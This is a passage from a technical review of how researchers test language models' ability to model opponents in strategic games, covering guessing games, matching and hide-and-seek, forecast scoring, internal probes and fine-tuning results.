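The researchers tested the value of probes on four models. The table gives the average distance from the hidden program, so lower is better. The best of five other programs drawn at random from the pool would average 0.35.

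| Model | Watching only | Watching and probing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro gained much from probing. Rahmani and colleagues report that probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but their table of averages shows that it hurt in five. Most of these results come from one run per hidden program, and in three of the five games, repeated runs of Gemma 4 31B gave quite different scores for the same program.

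Watching may work so well because 20 varied opponents already lead the hidden program into many different situations. A probe adds something only if it creates a situation in which two plausible explanations predict different actions. For example, a snake that always heads for the nearest food needs some way to choose between a vertical and a horizontal move that would bring it equally close, and ordinary games may rarely show which it prefers. GPT-5 wrote a probe that avoided walls and squares that were already occupied, so that the game would last longer and produce more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted probes that did nothing.

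Replacing the full record with a written summary of the hidden program's behaviour made GPT-5.4-mini much worse, raising its average distance from 0.23 to 0.35, but barely affected GPT-5. In a Bayesian variant, the model wrote five separate programs and a formula chose the one that best fitted the record. With GPT-5, this gave a distance of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for repeatedly revising one program, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the Bayesian variant used only one round of games.

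### Using the reconstruction to win

A reconstruction can be wrong in many details and still help an agent win. Rahmani and colleagues tested this by having five models write programs to beat 20 of the hidden programs. A model received the rules alone, the rules and a reconstruction, or the rules and the hidden program's code. In all three cases, it saw the results after each of five rounds and could revise its program.

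All five models won more often with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and more often still with the true code. The differences were small for GPT-5, because it soon found good strategies from the results alone. Weaker models such as DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast improved little by trial and error, so the extra information kept helping them.

The researchers also found that each model tended to gain more from the extra information against opponents it had struggled to beat with the rules alone. Part of this pattern is an artefact of how they calculated the gain, which was the win rate with the extra information minus the win rate without it. If a model was unlucky in the games without the information, its gain looked larger than it really was. A model that already wins nearly every game also has little room to improve.

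The test favoured the reconstructions, because for each game the researchers used the five hidden programs that the models had reconstructed most accurately. The hidden programs also never changed, whereas a real opponent might notice that someone is studying it and play differently.

### Reasoning depth in games played once

In a game played only once, the agent has no past play to learn from, so it has to forecast from the payoffs and its assumptions about the other player. Researchers often summarise its choices as a number of reasoning steps, but some games have a best move that requires no forecast.

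Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, used a two-player version of the game of guessing two thirds of the average. With two players, the average is the midpoint between the guesses, so two thirds of it is always closer to the lower guess. A player who guesses 0 therefore can't lose, whatever the opponent does. People often miss this. In the human data they used, only 12% of students and 38% of experts guessed 0.

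The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a number, either directly or after asking what the opponent was likely to guess. They wanted the models to imitate people rather than win, and Haiku's average reasoning level came closest to people's when it described the opponent first. But this step mostly led Sonnet away from the best answer. In the most striking case, Sonnet guessed 0 in 52 of 100 games when asked directly and in 8 of 100 after describing the opponent. A model that expects a guess of 33 may settle on 22, which beats 33 but loses to 0.

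They also disguised the game by changing the range to 100–200, in case the models were repeating familiar answers. The lower guess still wins, so the best answer is now 100. Both models sometimes gave numbers outside the range, Sonnet more often than Haiku, and describing the opponent first made this worse. An agent could make this mistake by applying the usual two-thirds formula without checking the limits. Two thirds of 150 is 100, but taking two thirds again gives 67, which is below the minimum.

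Trencsenyi and colleagues then subtracted 100 from the new guesses and compared them with the original ones, treating similar numbers as a sign that the models had generalised. This comparison is misleading because a player who reasons one step ahead should guess 33 in the original game and 100 in the new one, which becomes 0 after the subtraction. The two sets of guesses should therefore differ even if the player reasons the same way both times.

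Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, estimated language models' reasoning depth across 13 small games, with each model playing each game 30 times. Their method builds on the cognitive hierarchy model, allows for some randomness in choices, and finds the average number of reasoning steps that best explains each language model's choices. The table shows the estimates for three leading models in the basic version of three types of game.

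| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

GPT-o1's reasoning depth score drops from 4.7 steps to 0.1 when the game changes, which suggests that reasoning depth is not a stable property of a model. Its explanations suggest that in the competitive game it usually chose the option with the best worst case, sometimes assuming that the opponent wanted to hurt it. This rule ignores how the particular opponent is likely to play, yet it gave GPT-o1 the highest depth score of any model in that game. GPT-o3-mini more often predicted the opponent's likely choice and responded to it, while DeepSeek-R1 assumed that the opponent would pursue its own payoff. The written explanations are useful because the scores alone would have been misleading, although a model's explanation may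 not reflect how it actually made its choice.

Six models scored higher than the human participants in one standard game. This is weak evidence that the models generally reason more deeply than people, because scores vary so much from game to game.

### Telling the agent who it faces

The agent's forecast in a one-shot game also depends on who it thinks the opponent is. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), the prompts for the guessing game state that the other participants are human decision-makers. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested how much such a label matters. In October 2025, 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the many-player guessing game 50 times under each of three descriptions of their opponents: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you".

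The label clearly changed the guesses of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models, whether or not the prompt described the AI opponents as similar to them. The other seven, mostly older or smaller, showed no reliable difference or an odd pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 whoever the opponent was, and GPT-4.1 nano guessed 0.

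A guess of 20 corresponds to a little over two steps of reasoning, while 0 implies unlimited steps. Changing a few words about the other players can therefore make the same model look like a moderate or a perfect reasoner. Any measure of reasoning depth from this game partly reflects the model's assumptions about its opponents.

Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness, but a model could guess lower against AI models than against people just because it believes AI models reason more thoroughly. The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is more relevant to self-awareness, and 13 of the 21 models had the same typical guess against both. The average guess was slightly lower against "AI models like you" for 20 of the 21, but this may be because "like you" suggests a more capable opponent.

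These assumptions were also partly inaccurate. A guess of 20 is reasonable against people, since the best guess in Nagel's experiments was about 25. But the thirteen models that typically guessed 0 when told they faced other AI models went too low, because some of the other models guessed well above 0. If all 28 had played one another, the winning number would have been roughly 5 or 6.

People also form expectations from such labels. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played a three-player version against ChatGPT and Claude for a £3 prize, and expected the models to be rational and cooperative.

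A label gives the agent only a starting assumption, or prior. To show that it can also learn from play, an experiment has to let it observe the opponent and then check whether its forecast changes. Suppose an agent believes there is a 90% chance that an AI opponent plays the equilibrium and a 10% chance that it plays like a person. It also believes that an equilibrium player has a 1% chance of guessing above 20, and a human-like player a 70% chance. If the opponent guesses 30, the probability that it plays like a person rises to

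(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.07 / 0.079 ≈ 89%

So one observation should be enough to overturn the label, and the agent should guess much higher in the next round. Kim's experiment had no next round, so the results can't show whether the models would have adjusted.

Repeated games can test whether a model infers its opponent's strategy from its play. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a model must use a history of moves to identify its opponent's type from a list. The study looks for the answer in both the model's internal state and its written output, since a model might encode the opponent's type without using it.

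Researchers can also change the opponent's strategy halfway through, so that a label given at the start would not reveal the change. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) did this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The best-performing model adapted to the switch faster than people, although people cooperated more afterward. The comparison is tentative because only ten people took part.

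## Designing a test that separates modelling from a fixed script

A fixed script and an opponent model can produce the same moves. In a 50-round game, two players each choose 0 or 1, and the agent scores +1 each round if the choices match and −1 if they don't. If the opponent always plays 0, an agent that starts with 0 and follows win-stay/lose-shift wins every round, as would an agent with a perfect model of this opponent.

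If the opponent alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the script wins the first round, so it stays with 0 as the opponent moves to 1. It then shifts to 1 as the opponent returns to 0, and it loses the remaining 49 rounds this way. An agent that spots the alternation wins nearly all of them. The table gives total scores over 50 rounds for four agents that start with 0.

| Agent | Opponent always plays 0 | Opponent alternates |
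|---|---|---|
| Win-stay/lose-shift | +50 | −48 |
| Plays the opposite of the opponent's last move | −48 | +50 |
| Fictitious play, ties broken at random | +50 | −24 on average |
| Counts what followed each of the opponent's moves | +50 | +48 |

The second agent gets a perfect score against the alternating opponent without forecasting anything, so success against a single opponent is weak evidence of modelling. Failure can also mislead, because fictitious play does model its opponent but loses to the alternating one by counting how often each move was played and ignoring the order.

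In this game, an agent playing win-stay/lose-shift always copies its opponent's last move. So does an agent that expects its opponent to repeat that move and chooses the best response. The two agents play identically against every opponent, so a tester can't tell them apart from their moves alone and has to ask for forecasts, change what the agents know, or look inside them. A tester who picks the right opponents can still use moves to rule out many simple scripts.

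### Choosing and changing the opponents

The tester should start with opponents whose rules are known. A program is better for this than a person, because in every round the tester can calculate the probability of the program's next move and how much the agent could have inferred so far.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a language model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five programs. One always cooperates, one always defects and one plays at random. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, while "grim" cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. Suppose an agent considers all five equally likely, and both sides then cooperate for six rounds. A perfect reasoner would give the always-cooperate program, tit-for-tat and grim about 33% each. It would be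 almost certain that the opponent will cooperate next but could only guess which of the three it is facing, so asking for the type at this point would mean scoring a guess.

Next, the tester needs pairs of opponents that call for different responses to the same situation. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) used two such bots in rock-paper-scissors. The first repeats a winning move and "upgrades" after a loss, for instance from rock to paper. The second "downgrades" after a win, for instance from rock to scissors, and repeats a losing move. If the bot has just won with rock, the agent should play paper against the first bot and rock against the second. If the bot has just lost with rock, the agent should play scissors against the first and paper against the second. No rule based only on the last round can exploit both bots, so an agent that exploits both must have used earlier rounds to tell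 them apart.

The tester should also change the opponent's strategy mid-game without notice, though some changes are more informative than others. If the opponent in the matching game plays 0 for 25 rounds and then 1 for 25, win-stay/lose-shift loses only one round, so even a script with almost no memory can adapt quickly. Fictitious play loses all 25 rounds after the switch because the earlier 0s still outnumber the 1s. A switch from always 0 to alternating is a better test, because win-stay/lose-shift goes from winning every round to losing nearly every round.

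Some switches should come late in the game, because a short test would miss failures that appear only later. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports estimates of the opponent's type decoded from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. Early in the game, these estimates moved by about the right amount after each new observation, but later they moved too little.

### Disguising the game

Language models have presumably seen many discussions of the famous games in training, so they may play well from memory. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on games disguised to three degrees. The lightest disguise changes the cover story and the names of the actions. The next also changes the numbers. The strongest changes the payoffs so that the well-known result is no longer profitable.

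In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting and should therefore refuse anything lower. Bin Tareaf gave the models a fixed set of nine offers between 10 and 50. The only model trained to reason was also the only one to set its acceptance threshold correctly. Two others moved theirs part of the way, and two in the wrong direction.

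The overall rejection rate would have hidden these differences. Six of the nine offers were below 40, so a model that rejected two thirds of offers at random would have about the same rate as one that understood the rule. The responder doesn't need to forecast anything in this game, so the result is about recall and incentives. But a tester can change the payoffs in the same way in a game that does require forecasting.

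The labels and order of the actions can also affect a model's choices. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of the models Bin Tareaf tested. The models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* favoured any action called "A". They often chose it with a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but were much less reliable when the best response was "B". Sohail and colleagues replaced rock, paper and scissors with J, Q and Z for this reason. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study of 38 games, labels the actions in each trial with one of six neutral pairs of letters, chosen at random.

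A tester can check whether a disguise works by looking for signs that the model recognises the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a number-picking game with the same structure. In one version, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recognised tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning traces but still played almost perfectly, so its good play apparently didn't depend on recognising the game.

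Testers can also avoid familiar games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player card games, so no model could have memorised a solution. It compared 12 models on 50 of these games in over 40,000 matches. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, although its lead over GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models was within the margin of error. But each match was a single deal against an unidentified opponent, and the models remembered nothing from earlier deals. The ranking therefore measures general strategic skill in unfamiliar games, and is weak evidence of how well a model learns from a particular opponent's play.

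### Scoring the forecast

The tester should ask for a forecast and score it separately from the payoff. Let p be the true probability that the opponent plays 1, q the agent's forecast of that probability, and y the opponent's actual move, 0 or 1. *Beyond Successful Play* uses three scores, all of which are better when lower:

- Squared error is (q − p)². It requires knowing p, which is one reason to use programs as opponents.
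- The Brier score is (q − y)². It needs only the actual move, so it also works against people.
- Regret is the expected payoff of the best action minus that of the action the agent chose, with both calculated from p.

If p is 0.90, the expected payoff in the matching game is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for playing 1 and −0.8 for playing 0.

| Forecast | Squared error | Average Brier score | Best response to forecast | Regret |
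|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.1225 | 0.2125 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.2925 | 0 | 1.6 |

Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.90 lead to the same move and the same payoff, so they can be told apart only by their scores, even though the first is little better than a coin flip. The perfect forecast, 0.90, still has an average Brier score of 0.09 because the opponent takes the less likely action a tenth of the time.

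A tester can also choose payoffs so that agents with different forecasts make different moves. Suppose playing 1 earns 1 point if the opponent plays 1 and loses 3 points otherwise, while playing 0 always earns nothing. Playing 1 is then worthwhile only if the probability that the opponent plays 1 is above 0.75, so an agent that estimates this probability at 0.55 will play 0, and one that estimates it at 0.90 will play 1.

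These scores mean little without baselines. One baseline always forecasts 0.5. Another uses the frequency of the opponent's past moves, usually with one added to each count so that no count starts at zero. After three 1s and one 0, it forecasts a (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%, chance of another 1. The tester should also run scripts such as win-stay/lose-shift against the same opponents to see how much payoff they earn without forecasting.

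The constant baseline can be hard to beat. If the true probability alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, always answering 0.5 has a squared error of 0.01. An agent that answers 0.2 when the truth is 0.4, and 0.8 when it is 0.6, has an error of 0.04, yet always picks the better move. It has learned something about the opponent but is overconfident, so a fair description needs both its squared error and how often it picks the better move.

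An agent can earn more even when it predicts its opponent poorly. In the inspection game, Sohail and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much more when prompted to predict the opponent's choice before making its own, even though its predictions were right less than half the time. Across the study's groups of models and people, those that switched choices more often also tended to earn more. The prompt may have helped Gemini by breaking up repetitive play.

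Single-round regret also ignores how the opponent will react later. Defecting against the grim program in the games of Tirapongprasert and colleagues earns 5 points instead of 3 in that round, so cooperating appears to have a regret of 2. But the grim program then defects forever, which limits the agent to 1 point a round. According to the prompt, each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another, so the expected total is 10 points for cooperating throughout and about 7.3 for defecting from the start. Against opponents that react, the tester should calculate regret over the rest of the game.

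A test can have the agent watch a game instead of playing it. In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), a language model watches two rock-paper-scissors players and tries to identify how often each plays each move. This separates the agent's forecasts from its own choices, but an agent that forecasts well while watching may not do so unprompted while playing.

### Supplying true and false information

An information intervention shows whether an agent can use a fact about its opponent and whether it had already worked that fact out. The tester pauses a game and asks the agent for a forecast and a move under three conditions: with no extra information, with a true fact about the opponent, and with a fact taken from another game.

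Suppose the opponent has played 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The true statement is "this opponent alternates", and the shuffled one, taken from another game, is "this opponent always plays 1". An agent that already forecasts 0 gains nothing from the true statement. An agent that forecasts 0 only after reading it can use the information but didn't infer it. If the shuffled statement makes the agent forecast 1, the agent follows the prompt over six rounds of evidence. If shuffled statements help as much as true ones over many games, the benefit comes from something other than their content, such as a reminder to think about the opponent.

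The supplied fact shouldn't be the answer, because an agent that is told the probability of the next move can copy it. *Beyond Successful Play*, which applies this method to hide-and-seek, therefore also has a condition that supplies only what the opponent expects the agent to do. Shuffled facts also need checking, because some are close to the truth by chance and others couldn't be true given the history, which might let the agent notice that they're false.

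In GENSTRAT, showing a model the code of the program it was playing against raised its result by about 0.7 chips a game. That is a substantial gain, given that the best and worst models in the tournament were about three chips apart, and it suggests the models could use information they hadn't been able to infer. A bargaining test can similarly show the model the other side's priorities or reservation value.

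Stopping the game keeps the comparison fair because every condition has the same history, but it leaves out how a different move would have changed the rest of the game. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends letting the rest of a repeated game play out again after an intervention. A full test needs both versions, since the stopped game isolates the forecast and the continued game shows whether the information improves the final payoff.

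### Stated reasoning and fitted models

A model's written reasoning is easy to collect but may not explain its move. In one set of hide-and-seek games in *Beyond Successful Play*, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a prediction, its best reply and its final move. The final move always matched the stated best reply, but when the model was the seeker, that reply was right for its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, fewer than a coin flip would get right.

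Editing an agent's stated beliefs is a stronger test than reading them. *TriEx* (2026) edited the explicit beliefs that poker agents keep about the other players, and found that the agents' decisions changed. This shows that the beliefs affect play, but not that they are accurate.

Researchers can also fit cognitive models to an agent's choices. Each candidate model gives a probability to every choice the agent made, and the best candidate predicts those choices most accurately. If one candidate gives each of ten choices a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.6, the choices are (0.8 / 0.6)¹⁰, or about 18 times, as likely under the first. Researchers should then simulate the best candidate to check that it reproduces the agent's behaviour, because it may fit better than the others and still describe the agent poorly.

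Sohail and colleagues used this method to compare four explanations of play in the inspection game. People's choices best fitted "influence play", the strategy that takes the employer's reactions into account. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponent's sophistication and did better than people.

This is better evidence than payoff alone, but its strength depends on which candidates are compared and which opponents the agent faces. In the matching game, for example, win-stay/lose-shift and the agent that expects its opponent to repeat itself would fit any record equally well. The programs that Wang and colleagues fitted to rock-paper-scissors have the same limitation.

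### Theory-of-mind stories and their critics

Many researchers have tested theory of mind with stories instead of games. In the classic false-belief story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, then Anne moves it to a box. A child or a language model has to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved.

Language models now solve such stories, but small changes can make them fail. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Sclar and colleagues varied who enters, leaves, speaks or moves objects. On the resulting stories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to 0%. Sclar and colleagues searched for stories that would be hard for the models, so these figures reflect a bad case rather than typical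 performance. Adults also fail some altered stories, and both models are now old. Still, the failures suggest that a model may answer the standard story correctly by following a familiar template.

Sahin and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B produce right answers internally. They gave the models three kinds of problem with the same structure. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the picture shows it. The third is a few lines of Python in which a list changes, and the model has to say whether a second variable still holds the old value.

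Mostly the same attention heads affected the answers to all three tasks. Attention heads are the components that move information between different parts of a prompt. The researchers also took the pattern of activity in Qwen that marks an outdated photograph and added it while the model read about Alice. This shifted the answer about Alice's belief 111% as much as the pattern from belief stories did, and the pattern from Python code shifted it 75% as much.

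The models therefore seem to solve these stories with a general ability to track outdated information. That ability would help in a negotiation, for instance in remembering that a buyer hasn't seen the latest price list. But the stories don't require an agent to work out what someone wants or to choose a profitable response. The experiment used only three story templates and doesn't rule out other mechanisms that deal specifically with beliefs.

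### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a model's internal activity encodes beliefs about other parties. They usually use a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values that they train to predict something they already know, such as the opponent's type. They then test the probe on games not used in training.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues in which probes could separately read out what a story's character believes and what the reader knows. Later work found that the signal for the character's belief changed with irrelevant details of the prompt, while the signal for the reader's knowledge stayed fairly stable. The fragility seen in story tests therefore also appears inside the models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that probes could also separate true from false beliefs in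 models that process images or video.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* applied probes to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions. In the simplest games, choosing the best response to the forecast decoded by the probes would have earned more than the model's actual play about 95% of the time.

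The 95% figure shows that the models made poor use of the history in front of them, but it is weak evidence that they had accurately forecast the opponent's actions and failed to act on the forecast. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of games with the correct answers, which the models never saw. They also trained a simple predictor on the raw history, without the language model, and it came close to the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays each action, which is the estimate the 95% figure depends on.

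The evidence is stronger for the opponent's type because the raw-history predictor failed to identify it, so the models' internal activity contained information that a simple count could not supply. But when identifying the type required comparing payoffs as well as moves, the probes sometimes did little better than chance, while the larger models chose the best response more often than in the easier versions. These models may have chosen a move directly from the history and payoffs without working out the type.

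A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. The same study pushed the models' internal activity towards a different forecast of the opponent's play. Their choices moved closer to what that forecast implied in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the forecast had some influence on their play. The study had no access to GPT-5.4 mini's internal activity, so it compared the model's stated forecasts with its moves. The moves were almost optimal given those forecasts in games with two actions, and less so in games with three.

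Tirapongprasert and colleagues tracked a model's belief about its opponent as it formed. They interrupted a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 after every sentence of its reasoning, asked which of the five programs it was facing and what it would do, and recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows the results at the end of the reasoning, over 50 games against each program.

| Opponent | Correctly identified | Probability of the best action |
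|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 83% |
| Always defects | 96% | 94% |
| Random | 26% | 87% |
| Grim | 21% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 35% |

The model rarely recognised the random program but still played well against it, because defecting is the best response to an opponent that ignores the agent's moves. Its high score against the grim program is less impressive because, although defecting is the best action once the program has started to punish, the model had usually provoked the punishment itself. Tit-for-tat is the most revealing opponent because the best response is to cooperate, so the model's habit of defecting when unsure no longer helped. In nearly 95% of the rounds in which the model misidentified tit-for-tat, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer.

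Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method that estimates which words a model is disposed to produce later. In one round, words such as "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote any of them. In 74% of rounds across all games, words about exploitation appeared in the readout but never in the written reasoning. This criterion is fairly lenient, because a word counted if it was among the 20 likeliest candidates at any point in a long text. They did not test whether removing these hidden concepts would change the model's moves.

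## A worked test: hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Hanbo Xie, Yue Zhao and Robert Wilson combined most of these methods in *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026). They used the matching game from the previous section and added a second role. The seeker scores +1 if the two choices match and −1 if they differ, and the hider scores the reverse. In each condition, a language model plays 20 matches of 50 rounds. It sees every completed round but isn't told what kind of opponent it faces. A player who chooses at random averages zero against any opponent, and each additional round won adds two points.

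The six main opponents are programs. One picks at random with a bias towards one action, one learns which of its own actions have succeeded, and one plays win-stay/lose-shift. The other three are k-ToM programs, which model the agent, and k is the depth of their beliefs about the other player's beliefs. Before every round, the researchers can read two numbers from a k-ToM program: b, the probability it gives to the agent playing 1, and q, the probability that it will play 1 itself. They can therefore check the agent's forecast of the opponent's move against q, and its report of what the opponent believes against b.

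High scores against win-stay/lose-shift mean little in this game, because simple alternation beats a strict version of that script in either role.

### How a recursive opponent updates

An order-0 opponent treats the agent as a coin whose bias drifts over time. It forecasts the agent's next move from past moves and responds to that forecast, so it would count as a level-1 player in the terms used earlier. The textbook chapter *Reading Other Minds* sets out the calculation. The opponent stores an estimate μ of the log-odds that the agent will play 1 (zero means 50%, and positive values favour 1) and its uncertainty Σ about that estimate. It starts with μ = 0 and Σ = 1. After the agent plays c, which is 0 or 1, the opponent works out the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ)) that it had given to a 1, and then updates:

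new Σ = 1 / (1 / (Σ + v) + p(1 − p))

new μ = μ + new Σ × (c − p)

The second line shifts the estimate towards the agent's latest move, and shifts it further when that move was a surprise or the opponent was unsure. The volatility v is how much the opponent expects the agent's habits to drift between rounds. Its default value is about 0.14, which Xie and colleagues kept for their training experiments. Because the opponent adds v in every round, its uncertainty never shrinks to zero, and recent moves affect its estimate more than old ones. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) point out in *The Social Bayesian Brain* that the rule becomes ordinary fictitious play as v approaches zero.

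To get b, the opponent converts μ back into a probability after pulling it towards zero to allow for its uncertainty:

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ / √(1 + 0.36Σ)))

The opponent then compares its two actions. Playing 1 is worth d points more than playing 0, where d is 4b − 2 for a seeker and 2 − 4b for a hider. The opponent doesn't always take the better action. It plays 1 with probability q = 1 / (1 + e^(−d / 0.37)), where 0.37 is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. The table shows an order-0 hider facing a seeker that plays 1, 1 and then 0.

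| Seeker's moves so far | μ | Σ | b (hider expects a 1) | q (hider plays 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 60% | 26% |
| 1, 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 66% | 15% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 55% | 37% |

After two 1s, the seeker should switch to 0, because the hider will be there 85% of the time.

An order-1 opponent assumes that the agent is an order-0 player and runs the calculation above from the agent's side. Suppose an order-1 hider has played 1 twice. An order-0 seeker with the settings in the table would put the probability of another 1 at 66% and look there 85% of the time. The hider's b is therefore 85%, and it plays 1 only 2% of the time. In practice, the opponent has to estimate the agent's volatility and temperature. In R code by Enevoldsen and Waade, the opponent changes each estimate very slightly, checks how the simulated agent's choice would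 change, and shifts the estimate in the direction that would have predicted the agent's last move better.

An order-2 opponent simulates both an order-0 and an order-1 agent and learns which fits. If the order-0 simulation predicted a 1 with 80% probability, the order-1 simulation predicted it with 30%, and the agent played 1, then the opponent's confidence that it faces an order-0 agent rises from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 73%. According to the documentation of VBA, a modelling toolbox that includes these programs, the opponent's next forecast is the average of the two simulations' forecasts, weighted by its confidence in each. If the simulations now predict a 1 with 60% and 20% probability, the forecast is 49%.

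People can compete with these programs, but whether they win seems to depend on whether they think they are facing a mind. Devaine and colleagues had people play against k-ToM opponents that they presented either as hide-and-seek players or as slot machines. Participants beat the more sophisticated opponents in the hide-and-seek version and lost to them in the slot-machine version, although they saw the same kind of feedback in both.

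Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020), in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, found a similar effect in 24 neurotypical adults but none in 24 autistic adults. The autistic group did better than the neurotypical group against order 0 and worse against orders 1 and 2 when the game was social. Most autistic participants' choices best fitted "influence play", the inspection-game strategy that allows for the opponent's reactions. In simulations, that strategy beats order-0 opponents and loses to higher orders. Testing only against order-0 opponents would therefore miss the difference between influence play and deeper reasoning.

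### Live play

Larger language models didn't do steadily better. Against the order-2 opponent, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. All four scores are worse than random play, so the opponent was exploiting patterns in the models' moves.

Asking for more reasoning didn't help consistently either. The table gives the average score per match of GPT-OSS-20B as hider at three effort settings.

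| Opponent | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay/lose-shift | +28.6 | +33.9 | +30.4 |
| Order 1 | −6.0 | −4.3 | −0.6 |
| Order 2 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 |

Gemma 4 is a possible exception. As hider against order 2, it won 31% of rounds in its standard mode and 48% with thinking switched on. But the two runs used different software, and 48% is no better than a coin flip. With thinking on, it also scored +43.9 against win-stay/lose-shift, so a tester who used only that opponent would have thought it an excellent player.

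The researchers also asked models to describe the opponent's strategy, predict its next move and name the best response before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against order 2 by 9.0 points a match, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 14.1. Its gain as seeker was 1.7 points, which could be chance. The same request lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider against win-stay/lose-shift. A model can do well against that script with a simple pattern of moves, and having to describe the opponent's strategy first may disrupt it.

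The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.4 than for the Qwen models. GPT-5.4 played fresh games with and without the request, while the Qwen models' two sets of games came from separate runs that sometimes differed in software or wording. One of the older prompts mistakenly asked a hider to predict the opponent's "hiding action", but that can't explain Qwen2.5-32B's loss as seeker.

The separate fields also show where a smaller model goes wrong. As the previous section described, Qwen2.5-7B as seeker named the right response to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. As hider it did so in 959. With two actions available, a seeker should match the predicted move and a hider should choose the opposite, but the model tended to name the opposite in both roles. In a small test on recorded games, all 54 of GPT-5.4's choices fitted its predictions under each of three ways of asking.

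### Training a model to copy good moves

Xie and colleagues next fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions from its own games against the six opponents, replacing the model's move in each with the one that would have won the round. After this training, its average score against order 2 rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points a match as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider.

As seeker, that means winning about 26 rounds in 50 instead of 18. This is a large improvement, but random play would do about as well. Much of the gain could have come from the model becoming harder to predict, though it didn't become fully unpredictable. Against GPT-5.4 it scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider, while a random player would have averaged zero.

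To see whether such training also improves forecasts, the researchers tested a related model, which had trained on the same games but learned to fill in the opponent's strategy and next move as well as its own action. They showed it six recorded games of ten rounds and calculated its forecast from the relative probabilities it gave to the answers "0" and "1". Its mean squared error was 0.131, down from 0.168 before training but still higher than the 0.052 for a constant forecast of 50%. These figures correspond to typical errors of 0.36 for the trained model and 0.23 for the constant forecast.

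Overconfidence can't be the only cause. Within each game, all four models' forecasts were negatively correlated with the truth, so they tended to rise when the opponent became less likely to play 1. The sister model's reports of the opponent's beliefs also had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for a constant answer. Two other models that trained directly on those beliefs had an error of 0.015.

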